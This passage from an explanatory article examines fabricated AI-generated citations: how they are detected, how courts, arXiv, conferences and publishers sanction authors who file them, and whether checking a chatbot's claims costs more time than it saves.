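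Checking a flagged reference can take several searches. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, found no match in Semantic Scholar for 239 of 904 titles. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches by hand failed and some of its details were demonstrably invented. It did not count a reference with a missing author or venue if the work was still identifiable.

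### Who answers for the text

Courts hold lawyers responsible for the documents they file. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* discusses the state's first appellate decision on the subject. The court fined a lawyer $5,000 and held that lawyers may use AI, but that using it does not lessen their duty to verify facts and citations.

Responsibility can extend to people who never used the chatbot. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. ABA Journal reports that a court in Minneapolis also expects lawyers to do a basic check of the other side's citations, although it did not punish the lawyer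 who had failed to do so.

Everyone who signs a paper on arXiv takes full responsibility for its contents, however they produced them. In May 2026, arXiv spelled out a penalty for authors who plainly did not check a model's output. According to Research Information, they are banned for one year, and after that a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv. The rule requires "incontrovertible evidence", and CERN Courier (2026) gives hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments as examples. Given the false-flag rates above, a checker's output alone would be a poor basis for a ban.

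Conferences have begun to reject papers for the same reason. ICLR, a machine learning conference, ran an automatic checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications before review. The organizers reported a significant number of false flags, according to Kim and colleagues. Badalova and Mayr note that ACL, a computational linguistics conference, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted.

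Journal publishers leave more room for judgment. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends articles with doubtful references back to the author, and usually rejects them if such references make up more than a small proportion of the list. PLOS does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent, which the author's institution has to judge.

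Under English Wikipedia's guidance, quoted in Notabilias' *Footnotes that point to nothing* (2026), the burden for text known to come from a language model falls on "the editor who adds or restores" it. An editor who only restores a deleted paragraph must therefore answer for its sources too.

### Whether sanctions work

Courts can impose severe penalties for invented citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI-generated citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the attorneys who had uncovered them. A sanction can also count against a lawyer in later cases. The think tank AEI describes a judge who held a 2025 Wyoming sanction against a lawyer asking to appear in his court.

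It is less clear that penalties deter others. Rodriguez (2026), a professor of legal writing, points out that the Avianca decision of 2023 was supposed to be a warning, yet federal courts have since seen a rise in fictitious AI output. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts American decisions in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer: 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 10. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 465, a little more than twice the 2025 total, which was nearly fifteen times the 2024 total. The slower growth could mean that lawyers have become more careful, but these counts don't measure what share of filings contain errors.

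The arXiv ban is too recent to judge. Research integrity experts welcomed it but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv's workload supports their doubts. In September 2026, it received 40,363 submissions, twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris, 2026, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). On October 1, arXiv tightened its limit on submissions per author, but submissions still rose to 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

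These totals do not measure how many papers contain false references. A better test would be to compare unmatched references on arXiv before and after May 2026, using Zhao and colleagues' method, and to do the same for a preprint server that did not introduce a ban.

### Whether checking cancels out the time saved

The automated part of the check is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents per paper. The greater burden is on the writer's time, and a cheap tool can add to it. Kim and colleagues found that most of the small open models they tried flagged more than 95 percent of all references, which would leave a person to check nearly the whole list.

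Whether a chatbot saves time overall depends on how long each claim takes to verify. Suppose it saves 90 minutes of drafting on an article with 40 factual claims. If the writer has the sources open and needs two minutes per claim, checking takes 80 minutes, for a net saving of 10 minutes. If the writer first has to find a source and needs six minutes per claim, checking takes four hours, for a net loss of two and a half hours. After a full rewrite, a writer who doesn't compare the new version with the old one would have to check every claim again.

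This calculation slightly overstates the extra work a chatbot creates, because it counts all checking as extra. A writer who drafts alone also makes mistakes and should check for them. But that writer usually reads the source before writing the sentence, so part of the checking is done by the time the draft is finished. With a chatbot, the claim is often written before the writer has read a source for it.

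The doctors in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues saved time, but this does not settle the question, because they could judge most answers from their own knowledge. A journalist writing about a bicycle scheme in an unfamiliar city would have to look up nearly everything.

Using a chatbot is easier to justify if it works only from sources the writer has already read. Specialized search tools can also reduce the work. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references and found that academic tools such as Elicit and Consensus almost never invent them, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. The remaining problems are mostly small errors of detail and real papers that do not support the claim. These tools therefore save the writer much of step 4, which was already the quickest reference check, but do not reduce the work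 in step 6.

The argument against using a chatbot is that a writer who has to verify every claim must read the sources anyway, so the chatbot saves only the effort of writing, which may be the easier part of the job for an experienced writer. Fluent wording can also make an error harder to notice, as with the figure of 12 percent "a year".

Small edits are often better made by hand. To cut 80 words from the bicycle article, the writer had to write a request, read sixteen marked changes and undo two. Cutting the words by hand would probably have taken about as long and would not have changed the manager's quotation.
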